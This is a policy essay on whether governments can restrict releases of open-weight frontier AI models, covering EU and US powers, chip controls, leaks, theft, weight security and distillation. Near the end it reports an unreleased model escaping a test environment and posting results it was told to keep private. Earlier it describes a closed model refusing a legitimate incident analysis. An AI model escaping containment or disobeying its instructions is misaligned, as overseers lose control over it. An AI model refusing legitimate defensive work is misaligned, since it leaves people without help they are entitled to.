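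This power is clearer than any in American law, but the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. A company that publishes the weights as soon as it releases a model could therefore argue that the Commission had no power to restrict the model beforehand, even though the Commission had been notified months earlier. The Commission is in a better position if the company first offers the model in Europe as a service, because the model is then on the market and officials could test it and try to stop the company from publishing the weights.

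The Act also applies to foreign companies. Offering a model as a free download in the course of business counts as putting it on the EU market, so a Chinese developer whose weights Europeans can download may have the same duties as Mistral. But the Commission can enforce those duties only if the company has something to lose in Europe, such as customers, staff or bank accounts. A company with none of these could ignore a fine and leave the weights online.

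Even an obedient company could only delete its own copy, block European internet addresses, or change the licence so that Europeans had no right to use the model. Meta used its licence this way in 2024, when it withheld the rights to its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. But the file was the same everywhere, and a licence will not stop someone who is planning a crime. None of these measures would affect an attacker outside Europe who wanted to use the model against a European hospital.

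MacCarthy thinks critics exaggerate such problems. Most people get weights from well-known hosting sites or run models on rented servers, and governments can regulate both. He argues that an American ban on models that fail safety tests would drive dangerous models underground, as gun laws do with guns, and make them harder to obtain. This is a reasonable case for using market rules to reduce casual misuse. Unlike a gun, however, one hidden copy of a model can supply everyone who finds it. MacCarthy also accepts that American law can't reach offshore hosts and that dealing with them requires cooperation, especially with China.

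The EU has the most power over developers based there, currently mainly Mistral. With these developers, the Commission can combine early notice, tests and a credible threat of fines, and it could probably delay a release in practice by raising concerns at the right moment. When a developer is based elsewhere, the Commission can influence who sells or uses its model in Europe, but it cannot keep the weights from spreading.

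The table compares federal powers in the United States with those of the Commission.

| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a release | No clear power. Commerce could try an export order or narrow the exemption for published technology, but a court might block either. | No approval needed before publication. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market, but cannot recall copies. |
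| Delay a release | Only if the developer agrees. The voluntary review lasts up to 30 days and reportedly leaves out open weights. | No fixed waiting period. The Commission could try to delay open weights if the company already offers the model in Europe as a service. |
| Demand tests | No general federal duty. Developers submit models voluntarily. | Yes, for models with systemic risk, including open-weight ones. The Commission can also run its own tests. |
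| Withdraw service access | Commerce achieved this within hours in June 2026, on disputed legal authority. | Yes, within the EU, since August 2026. |

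## What happens when a developer outside the arrangement releases?

If a developer outside the arrangement publishes a model with the dangerous capability, the restriction no longer keeps that capability from anyone. The member states have gained some time, and they can try to win the outsider over before its next model. Their chances depend on who the outsider is. It may be the other major developer state, as when the United States restricts releases and China does not. Or both may restrict releases while a company in a third country, such as France, publishes. The first situation partly occurred in the summer of 2026, but the second has not yet occurred.

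### One state restricts, another publishes

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order from the American government. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let officials approve every customer for GPT-5.6, Dawn reported. In the same month Z.AI published GLM-5.2. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

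The government was limiting service access to closed models, so these events did not test a release restriction. Kimi K3 also did not fill a gap left by the order, because customers had regained access to Fable 5 almost four weeks before Kimi K3's weights appeared.

A release by an outside developer can take customers from the restricting state's companies well before it makes the restriction useless against misuse. Over the summer, customers who lost Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 for ordinary work and keep it whatever either government decided later, but they had no equal substitute for hacking. Even Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in the British and American tests.

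American supporters of open models worry most about losing customers to Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that if the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, China's progress would not slow and the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The forecast is plausible, but market share has little bearing on misuse, since an attacker can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one. If an American model would have been the first with a dangerous skill, withholding it still delays public access to that skill until a Chinese developer catches up and publishes.

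### Did the June order drive users away?

The most cited figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many models. Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, and that China's DeepSeek had taken a clear lead.

The order cannot explain most of that fall, because it came on 12 June. The share fell by 22 percentage points over five months, or more than four points a month, so it would probably have kept falling in June without the order. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short for its removal to reduce usage much. Identifying the order's effect would require weekly figures showing that the decline sped up after 12 June. Even then, GLM-5.2 came out the same month and could have caused the change.

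Price better explains the long decline. Closed models were getting more expensive, and open ones had become good enough for many tasks. The trend also continued after the government lifted the order. In October, more than three months later, the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). OpenRouter's data probably overstate the shift, since the service attracts customers who like to switch between models and the data exclude those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

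Other evidence confirms that American companies use Chinese models, but not that they do so because of the order. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The only direct evidence of the order's effect is what a few users told reporters. Haitham Mengad, who runs an AI music start-up, called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI said that depending on one frontier model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable". Their remarks show that the order gave some customers a new reason to switch, but not how many did.

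### What outsiders would lose

A government can end foreign users' access to a closed model, but not to a model they have already downloaded. On 2 June Anthropic gave several European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its closed model Mythos 5 so that they could find flaws in their own software. Ten days later the American government's order ended their access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, write from a Swedish point of view that Europe's strongest cyber capability is now "revocable at that government's discretion".

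A release restriction would not have caused this problem, because Anthropic never offered Mythos 5 for download. The members of an arrangement could guarantee access more firmly to countries that depend on a service, either by promising not to cut them off except for stated reasons or by letting a foreign government run a guarded copy on its own machines. But a restriction would take away the open models that Europeans can fall back on today, which are a few months behind the frontier. After June, a promise from Washington would be a weak replacement, so outsiders would have good reason to insist on the guarded copy.

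China's objection concerns fairness and the chance to catch up. GZERO Media reported that in July Xi Jinping presented open models as a fairer alternative to closed American ones. Publishing also helps Chinese companies because developers elsewhere improve the companies' models for free. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that this helps a company "trying to catch or displace an incumbent". Poorer countries have a different interest in open models, because most of their governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to train a frontier model and so adapt open ones.

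Those countries would lose little under a narrow restriction. They could keep using every model already published and any model below the danger threshold, and the members could release a restricted model once defences had improved. Rakuten built Japan's largest model on one that DeepSeek had published 15 months earlier, so a delay of a few months would hardly have affected Rakuten. Moonshot would lose much more, since people download its newest model because it is both free and close to the frontier. A rule that treated all companies alike would therefore take away the main commercial strategy of China's developers but not that of Anthropic and OpenAI.

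Many companies suspect that this is the real purpose. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, former Commerce Department official Christopher Padilla called the American dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly lobbied for limits on Chinese models, which undercut their prices. Companies opposing the limits also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services.

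The best safeguard against disguised protectionism is to apply the same tests to every model, whatever its country of origin. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes this and calls the idea that only Chinese open models are too risky a "smokescreen for protectionism". American policy has not been neutral. The White House left Chinese open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, as The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported, while some officials were considering restricting them. Restricting models without testing them first makes the accusation of protectionism easy to believe. Even equal tests would favour companies that never publish weights, but members could limit that advantage by keeping the restricted list short and the delays brief.

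### The July letter

The most prominent industry objection is an open letter of 24 July, on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI signed late, despite its reported lobbying, and Anthropic did not sign. Despite the title, the signatories include SAP and Siemens from Germany, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, AI21 from Israel and Sakana AI from Japan. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing would therefore begin with some of the most likely third-country developers already opposed to early restrictions.

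The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since outsiders cannot see when such a model has been breached or is going wrong. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find faults in an open model. An incident that same month supports their argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and got the analysis it needed.

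But having many copies makes a fault harder to repair. The signatories acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. As for Hugging Face, a closed provider could approve defenders in advance and give them a version that does not refuse. Providers had not made this work reliably by July, so a restriction that began without such a scheme would harm some of the people it was meant to protect. The letter is persuasive against a general ban on open weights. However, the signatories offer no answer for a model whose first release would itself cause the disaster, except to oppose "premature" restrictions and ask for protections tied to harms already demonstrated.

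### Banning an outsider's models at home

American officials have spent more than a year looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department drafted rules as early as the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. After Kimi K3 came out, officials discussed sanctions, a declaration of national emergency, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. In August they set aside the strongest options after the technology industry protested.

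They had not adopted a ban by 20 November. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said the administration was considering a milder rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts American exports to the companies on it. Z.AI's experience suggests this would achieve little. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025, and the company published GLM-4.5 about six months later, as Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* recounts. Z.AI has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the listing did not stop Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

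A real ban on use would remove a Chinese model from most large American companies. But attackers would keep their copies, and some legitimate users would switch to other providers. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring big cloud companies off Chinese models would push start-ups towards "sketchier providers". A ban might also put little pressure on the developer. When an American company runs free weights on rented American servers, it pays the cloud provider, and the developer may receive little of that money.

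Conditional market access is a more sensible way to change the developer's behaviour. Under Just Security's proposal, any model could enter the American market after passing tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and officials could remove it if later tests revealed a fault. China could hardly object in principle, because it already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. However, the tests would have to take place before publication to affect a first release.

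### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose putting much more trade at stake. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Member countries would then ban imports of goods whose production relied on AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. National regulators would oversee the developers, so a country would not have to show its developers' secrets to foreign inspectors.

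Suppose the standards required countries to control releases, and one country refused. Its developers could still publish, but its carmakers could lose their export markets if they had used the country's AI to design their cars. The penalty would give powerful industries a reason to lobby for the restriction. It would also apply before any dangerous release, because the organisation would judge the country's laws rather than wait for a company to publish.

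Trade sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. They recommend seeking a broad agreement while a smaller group starts on its own. The smaller group could make progress sooner, and holdouts would have more reason to negotiate if they knew the others could go ahead without them.

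The plan has a practical weakness with open models. Customs officers would have to know which AI had contributed to a product, and companies can adapt an open model until its origin is hard to recognise. Many goods made in member countries would also rely on the outsider's models, as Airbnb's and Cursor's products do now.

Against China, the members would also have to be willing to start a major trade dispute. The American government has hesitated over much less. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that in November President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one Singapore company, suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A threat to stop importing Chinese goods would therefore not be very credible, though the same threat against a smaller country would be.

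### Cutting off rented chips

Governments can also make it harder for an outsider to train its next model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, suggests that countries outside the agreement could lose the right to rent AI chips in member countries. Belfield expects the supply of chips to be easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear goods. A single company controls many steps in making chips, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers. But he warns that limits on chip access also encourage smuggling, more efficient training and domestic chip industries.

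The United States tightened its own limits on 19 November 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies already could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides a large amount of computing power from these chips to a company with headquarters or a parent in China. It also covers Macau and countries such as Russia and Iran.

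The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of a newer and faster type. A Malaysian data centre that rented 1,000 H100s to Moonshot would exceed it. Data centres that share work on a task count as one. The rule applies to chips already installed, so the Malaysian operator could need a licence even if it had bought them years ago. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one.

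Under the threshold, a company could still train a modest model on rented chips without a licence, but it could not train a larger one quickly. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that in training. At this rate, 750 H100s would need about seven months to do the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and more than two years to match the largest Chinese runs, at about 2 × 10^25.

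The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. That bill has passed only the House of Representatives. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

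Two Chinese developers already expect delays, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but may not release it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

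The chip rule only partly explains the delays. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, and one source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation. But Moonshot's estimate depends directly on losing access to chips. The company reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and has been looking for computing power in Europe, where operators with Nvidia chips would need a licence above the same threshold. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect. The pressure seems able to delay the largest models by some months, but it has not stopped releases.

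### Does pressure bring an outsider in?

In China's first response to the rule, a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures", VOA reported. Governments often say such things, so the statement alone is weak evidence that Beijing has hardened its position. Chinese companies' actions over the past two years are more informative.

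Chinese AI companies have responded to chip limits by trying to rely less on American chips. In July 2025, Chinese model developers and chipmakers formed an alliance. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with official encouragement, and had to delay the model when the attempt failed, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the new rule will widen the American lead for a while but make China's industry less vulnerable later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will lose much of its leverage.

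Chip limits can encourage the open release that a restriction is meant to prevent. A company without enough chips to serve its own customers can publish the weights and let others run the model. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* gives this as one reason DeepSeek and Moonshot chose open release. If the November rule leaves Moonshot shorter of chips, it may have more reason to publish Kimi K4.

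Under the rule, China also gains nothing in return for restraint. The rule applies to companies because of where they are based, so Moonshot would face the same limits even if it kept every future model private. Officials will review licence applications case by case, so they could approve computing power for companies that submit models to tests before publication. Alternatively, Washington could offer Beijing the same access in return for a binding rule. Neither government is known to have tried such a bargain, so the hostile reaction in November does not show that China would refuse one. The offer would be most valuable to China while its developers still need Nvidia's chips.

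China may also decide to restrict the most dangerous models for its own reasons. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models like Mythos are risky, "China will also not want them to be open". A Chinese company's model could help criminals attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. If Beijing comes to see the danger this way, pressure over chips could discourage restrictions by making them look like a concession to Washington.

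### When both restrict and a third country does not

Suppose the United States and China both restrict releases, and Mistral, in France, develops a model with the same dangerous skill. The two states would have more leverage over France than either has over the other. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and China has the main emerging alternative. If both governments made access to chips conditional on a release restriction, a French developer would have almost no other source. France also depends on trade with both countries, so import bans would be a more serious threat.

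Mistral would have more to gain from publishing its models under this arrangement than it does today. Everyone who now builds on Kimi, GLM or Qwen would be looking for a new supplier, and Mistral could be the only one with an open model near the frontier. The French government might welcome a European company in that position. France could also repeat every objection that outsiders made in 2026, and add that two rivals had settled the matter between themselves.

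Pressure might also lead more countries to develop frontier models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want middle-sized economies to build them together, so that no foreign government can cut off their access. Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, but new methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the largest scale. Every interruption of service like the one in June strengthens the case for such a project.

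An offer would probably work better than a threat for these countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey ask for access to frontier models and influence over how developers train and test them. Trager and colleagues likewise want countries without frontier developers on the board of the organisation they propose. The United States and China could give France and its partners a vote on which models to restrict and guaranteed access to the models they hold back. Both concessions would have to come before Mistral had the dangerous model, because afterwards France could publish it while negotiations continued.

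## How could a restricted model spread without being released?

A model's abilities can spread even if a government forbids its release. Someone might leak the weights, so that anyone can download them, or steal the weights and keep them secret. Another developer might use distillation, which means training its own model on the restricted model's answers, to copy some of the abilities without the weights. These routes differ greatly in who gains the capability, although American companies and officials often describe distillation as theft too.

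| Event | Who gains the capability | Can others detect it? | What a release restriction still achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Anyone who downloads the file | Yes, because the file is public | Nothing for that model, though later models stay private |
| Secret theft | The thief, and anyone the thief shares it with | Often not | It keeps the model from everyone else until the thief publishes or loses it |
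| Distillation | The developer of the copy, which gets part of the ability | The provider may notice a large campaign | It keeps the original private, but stops publication of the copy only if the copier's state also restricts releases |

### Two leaks and what they had in common

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of one of Mistral's customers. Neither company could get the copies back. The leaks did little known harm, mostly because the models were not very dangerous.

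Both developers had given copies to outsiders they trusted. Members might likewise offer guarded copies to foreign governments, and each copy would be another place from which the weights could leak.

There is no publicly confirmed leak or theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The best-known leak of the period involved documents. In March 2026, a badly configured website system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, including draft announcements of its unreleased Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The incident is only weak evidence about how secure model weights are, because a company can protect them much better than its draft blog posts.

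The lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that nobody has posted a frontier model's weights publicly, since users would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against secret theft. A thief who wants to keep an advantage will stay quiet, and the victim may not know about the theft or may not want customers to know.

### If the thief keeps the weights

A state that steals a model can run it, study it and train it further in secret, and other governments would struggle to find out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how inspectors could detect secret AI research and finds that data centres and chips are the only inputs that are easy to see. Running a stolen model would be even harder to detect, because the thief can skip the large training run that produced it. Governments would probably have to rely on spies and whistleblowers.

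A release restriction would still serve most of its purpose after a secret theft. Hendrycks and colleagues fear publication more than theft by a rival superpower, which has its own reasons not to share a model with terrorists. If China stole a restricted American model and kept it secret, the balance of power might change, but a terrorist group would be no closer to getting the model.

This protection depends on who steals the model. A criminal group might sell copies to many buyers, and a government might publish a stolen model to embarrass its rival. Someone else can also steal the model from the thief. Every additional holder makes a later leak more likely, and the original developer's safeguards don't bind new holders.

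### Which attackers can a developer keep out?

The most widely used scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably resist. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

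| Level | Strongest attacker the developer can probably resist |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable state agencies |

It is hard to say how secure developers are, because they do not publish their security levels. The speaker in a FAR.AI talk, *Security*, appears to acknowledge this before offering her own estimate. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company from that claim. That would leave it short of SL5, and perhaps of SL3, since SL3 covers insiders. The statement is more than a year old, and Anthropic's security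 may have improved since.

Other evidence suggests that SL5 is some way off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first attempt to write out the requirements in detail, appeared only in May 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, which would be unnecessary if American developers had already done so. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* calls AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly", though this is a journalist's judgement, and the incidents behind the article involved models escaping from test environments rather than theft.

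In one of those incidents, an unreleased OpenAI model had instructions to keep its benchmark results private, but it got onto the internet and posted the results publicly. It did not publish any weights, but a developer that has to guard against human insiders may also have to guard against its own models.

### Why a restriction needs a security duty

Restricting a model makes it more valuable to steal. Nobody has to break into Moonshot to get Kimi K3, because the weights are free to download. If China had forbidden that release, criminals, competitors and foreign governments would all have had a reason to steal the model. A longer restriction also makes theft more rewarding, because stealing a model that will stay private for two years gives the thief a two-year head start, compared with one month for a model due for release in a month.

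Keeping weights secure long-term would be a bigger change for developers that usually publish them. They have had to keep each model secret only until its release, so they have had less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to pay for strong security. A restriction that began without a security requirement would leave highly sought-after models with companies that had never needed to guard a model's weights for long.

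The risk also adds up over time. Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose eight developers hold a restricted model, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to someone who publishes them. If the chances are independent, there is a 15% chance of at least one leak in the first year and a 28% chance within two years. If better security halved each developer's annual risk to 1%, the two-year figure would fall to 15%, so the restriction could last twice as long for the same risk of a leak.

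Existing rules offer only partial protection against theft. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect those models from theft. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. But an order to agencies is weaker than a legal duty on developers, and it does not protect models held in China or France.

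SL3 would be a reasonable minimum for a restriction aimed at misuse, because it protects against the criminals and insiders most likely to sell or publish the weights. Requiring SL5 from the start would also protect against states, but few developers could comply soon. Members could raise the requirement as models became more dangerous.

Guarding the weights would not keep the developer's methods secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that useful techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A rival who learns a better training method may be able to build its own equivalent of the restricted model sooner.

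### What Anthropic says Chinese developers took

AI companies routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Meta, for example, said it used distillation for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model it released in August 2026. The dispute is about companies that train on a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to members of Congress the same month. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

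Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers. Between them, the two reports give a number of exchanges for every developer except SenseTime.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
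| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Z.AI | | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The totals are an imperfect measure of how much any company learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Some of the traffic may therefore have served customers without improving a model. The totals also cover different periods, so the table does not rank the companies by daily activity.

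Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with these developers on price and wants stricter limits on their access to chips. Outsiders cannot check its records, but it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against six Chinese developers. They called distillation the "core" of those companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. This makes Anthropic's account somewhat more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same American companies. Large-scale copying of some kind probably took place, but it is harder to tell how much it contributed to the resulting models.

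### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the most specific accusation on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The agencies repeated the claim in September, alleging that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 in the later stages of K3's training, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

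VOA reported that Moonshot told Chinese media K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also played down distillation, telling DW that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

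The dates limit what Fable 5 could have contributed. The public could use it for about three days in June, before the American government's order, and for about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it had less than three weeks to use Fable 5, so it must have trained K3's base model largely or entirely beforehand. But that was enough time to collect useful material for the final stages of training. At about 250,000 exchanges a day, the average rate implied by Anthropic's figures for Moonshot, the company could have gathered over 4 million.

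The Moonshot entry in Anthropic's September report describes copying from Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and mentions neither Fable nor K3. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out. The public evidence makes it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but little of it indicates that Fable 5 in particular explains K3's performance.

### How much ability does a copy inherit?

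In early experiments, distillation seemed superficial. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but the copies had barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge, and the researchers concluded that a better base model would help more.

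Later results were stronger for reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%. Distillation therefore carried over most of R1's ability on this test. However, DeepSeek owned both R1 and the data and could use R1's full reasoning, whereas providers such as Anthropic try to hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

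These experiments did not measure hacking or laboratory skills. Anthropic says its research found that copying a frontier model's general reasoning can help another model reach dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning is useful for almost any task, but Anthropic gives no figures. Kratsios conceded in an April memo that copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

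Kimi K3 fits that more modest view. Whatever Moonshot took from Claude, the British and American institutes found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would mainly slow the updates Chinese companies make between flagship models, while limits on computing power would do more to slow the flagships. Distillation seems able to help a capable developer catch up sooner, but the developer still needs a strong base model of its own.

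### Limiting distillation

A release restriction does not prevent distillation, because a copier only needs to be able to use the model as a service. Restricting who may use the service works better. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Filters may also help protect particular skills. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3 and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. But Z.AI then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. Members of an arrangement would therefore need similar protections for every model with the dangerous skill, or copiers would use the least protected one.

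Outsiders would want dependable access to the members' models in return for giving up open-weight models, and stricter limits on using the models as a service would conflict with that. The members could offer most foreign users a version with the dangerous skills blocked and give the full version only to vetted users.

Courts are unlikely to do much to stop distillation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A release restriction can avoid that problem if it applies to models based on what they can do, regardless of how they were trained. If China belonged to the arrangement, Moonshot would need permission to publish a dangerous model even if it had copied every ability from Claude. Otherwise, it could publish the copy without permission.

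## How quickly does training a near-frontier model become cheaper?

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability probably falls by a factor of about ten each year, although plausible estimates range from two to 50 or more. The cost of training the best model in the world still keeps rising. The fall in computation matters more for a release restriction because it determines how soon developers elsewhere can reproduce a dangerous capability.

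The cost of training frontier models is rising steeply, while the cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling steeply. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts current frontier runs at about $500 million and forecasts $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Epoch AI figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) show the cost of the final training run growing 3.5 times a year since 2020. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example of falling costs. Training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a decline of almost a factor of four a year.

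### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a capability costs *C*₀ when it first appears, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it costs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

and the time until it costs some smaller amount *C* is log(*C*₀/*C*) / log *g*. The table works this out for a capability that first costs $100 million.

| Yearly factor *g* | Cost after two years | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million |
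|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $11 million | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | $2.8 million | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 | $390,000 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | $28,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A few states might control everyone who can spend $100 million on a training run, but they could not control all the thousands of companies and many universities that could find $1 million.

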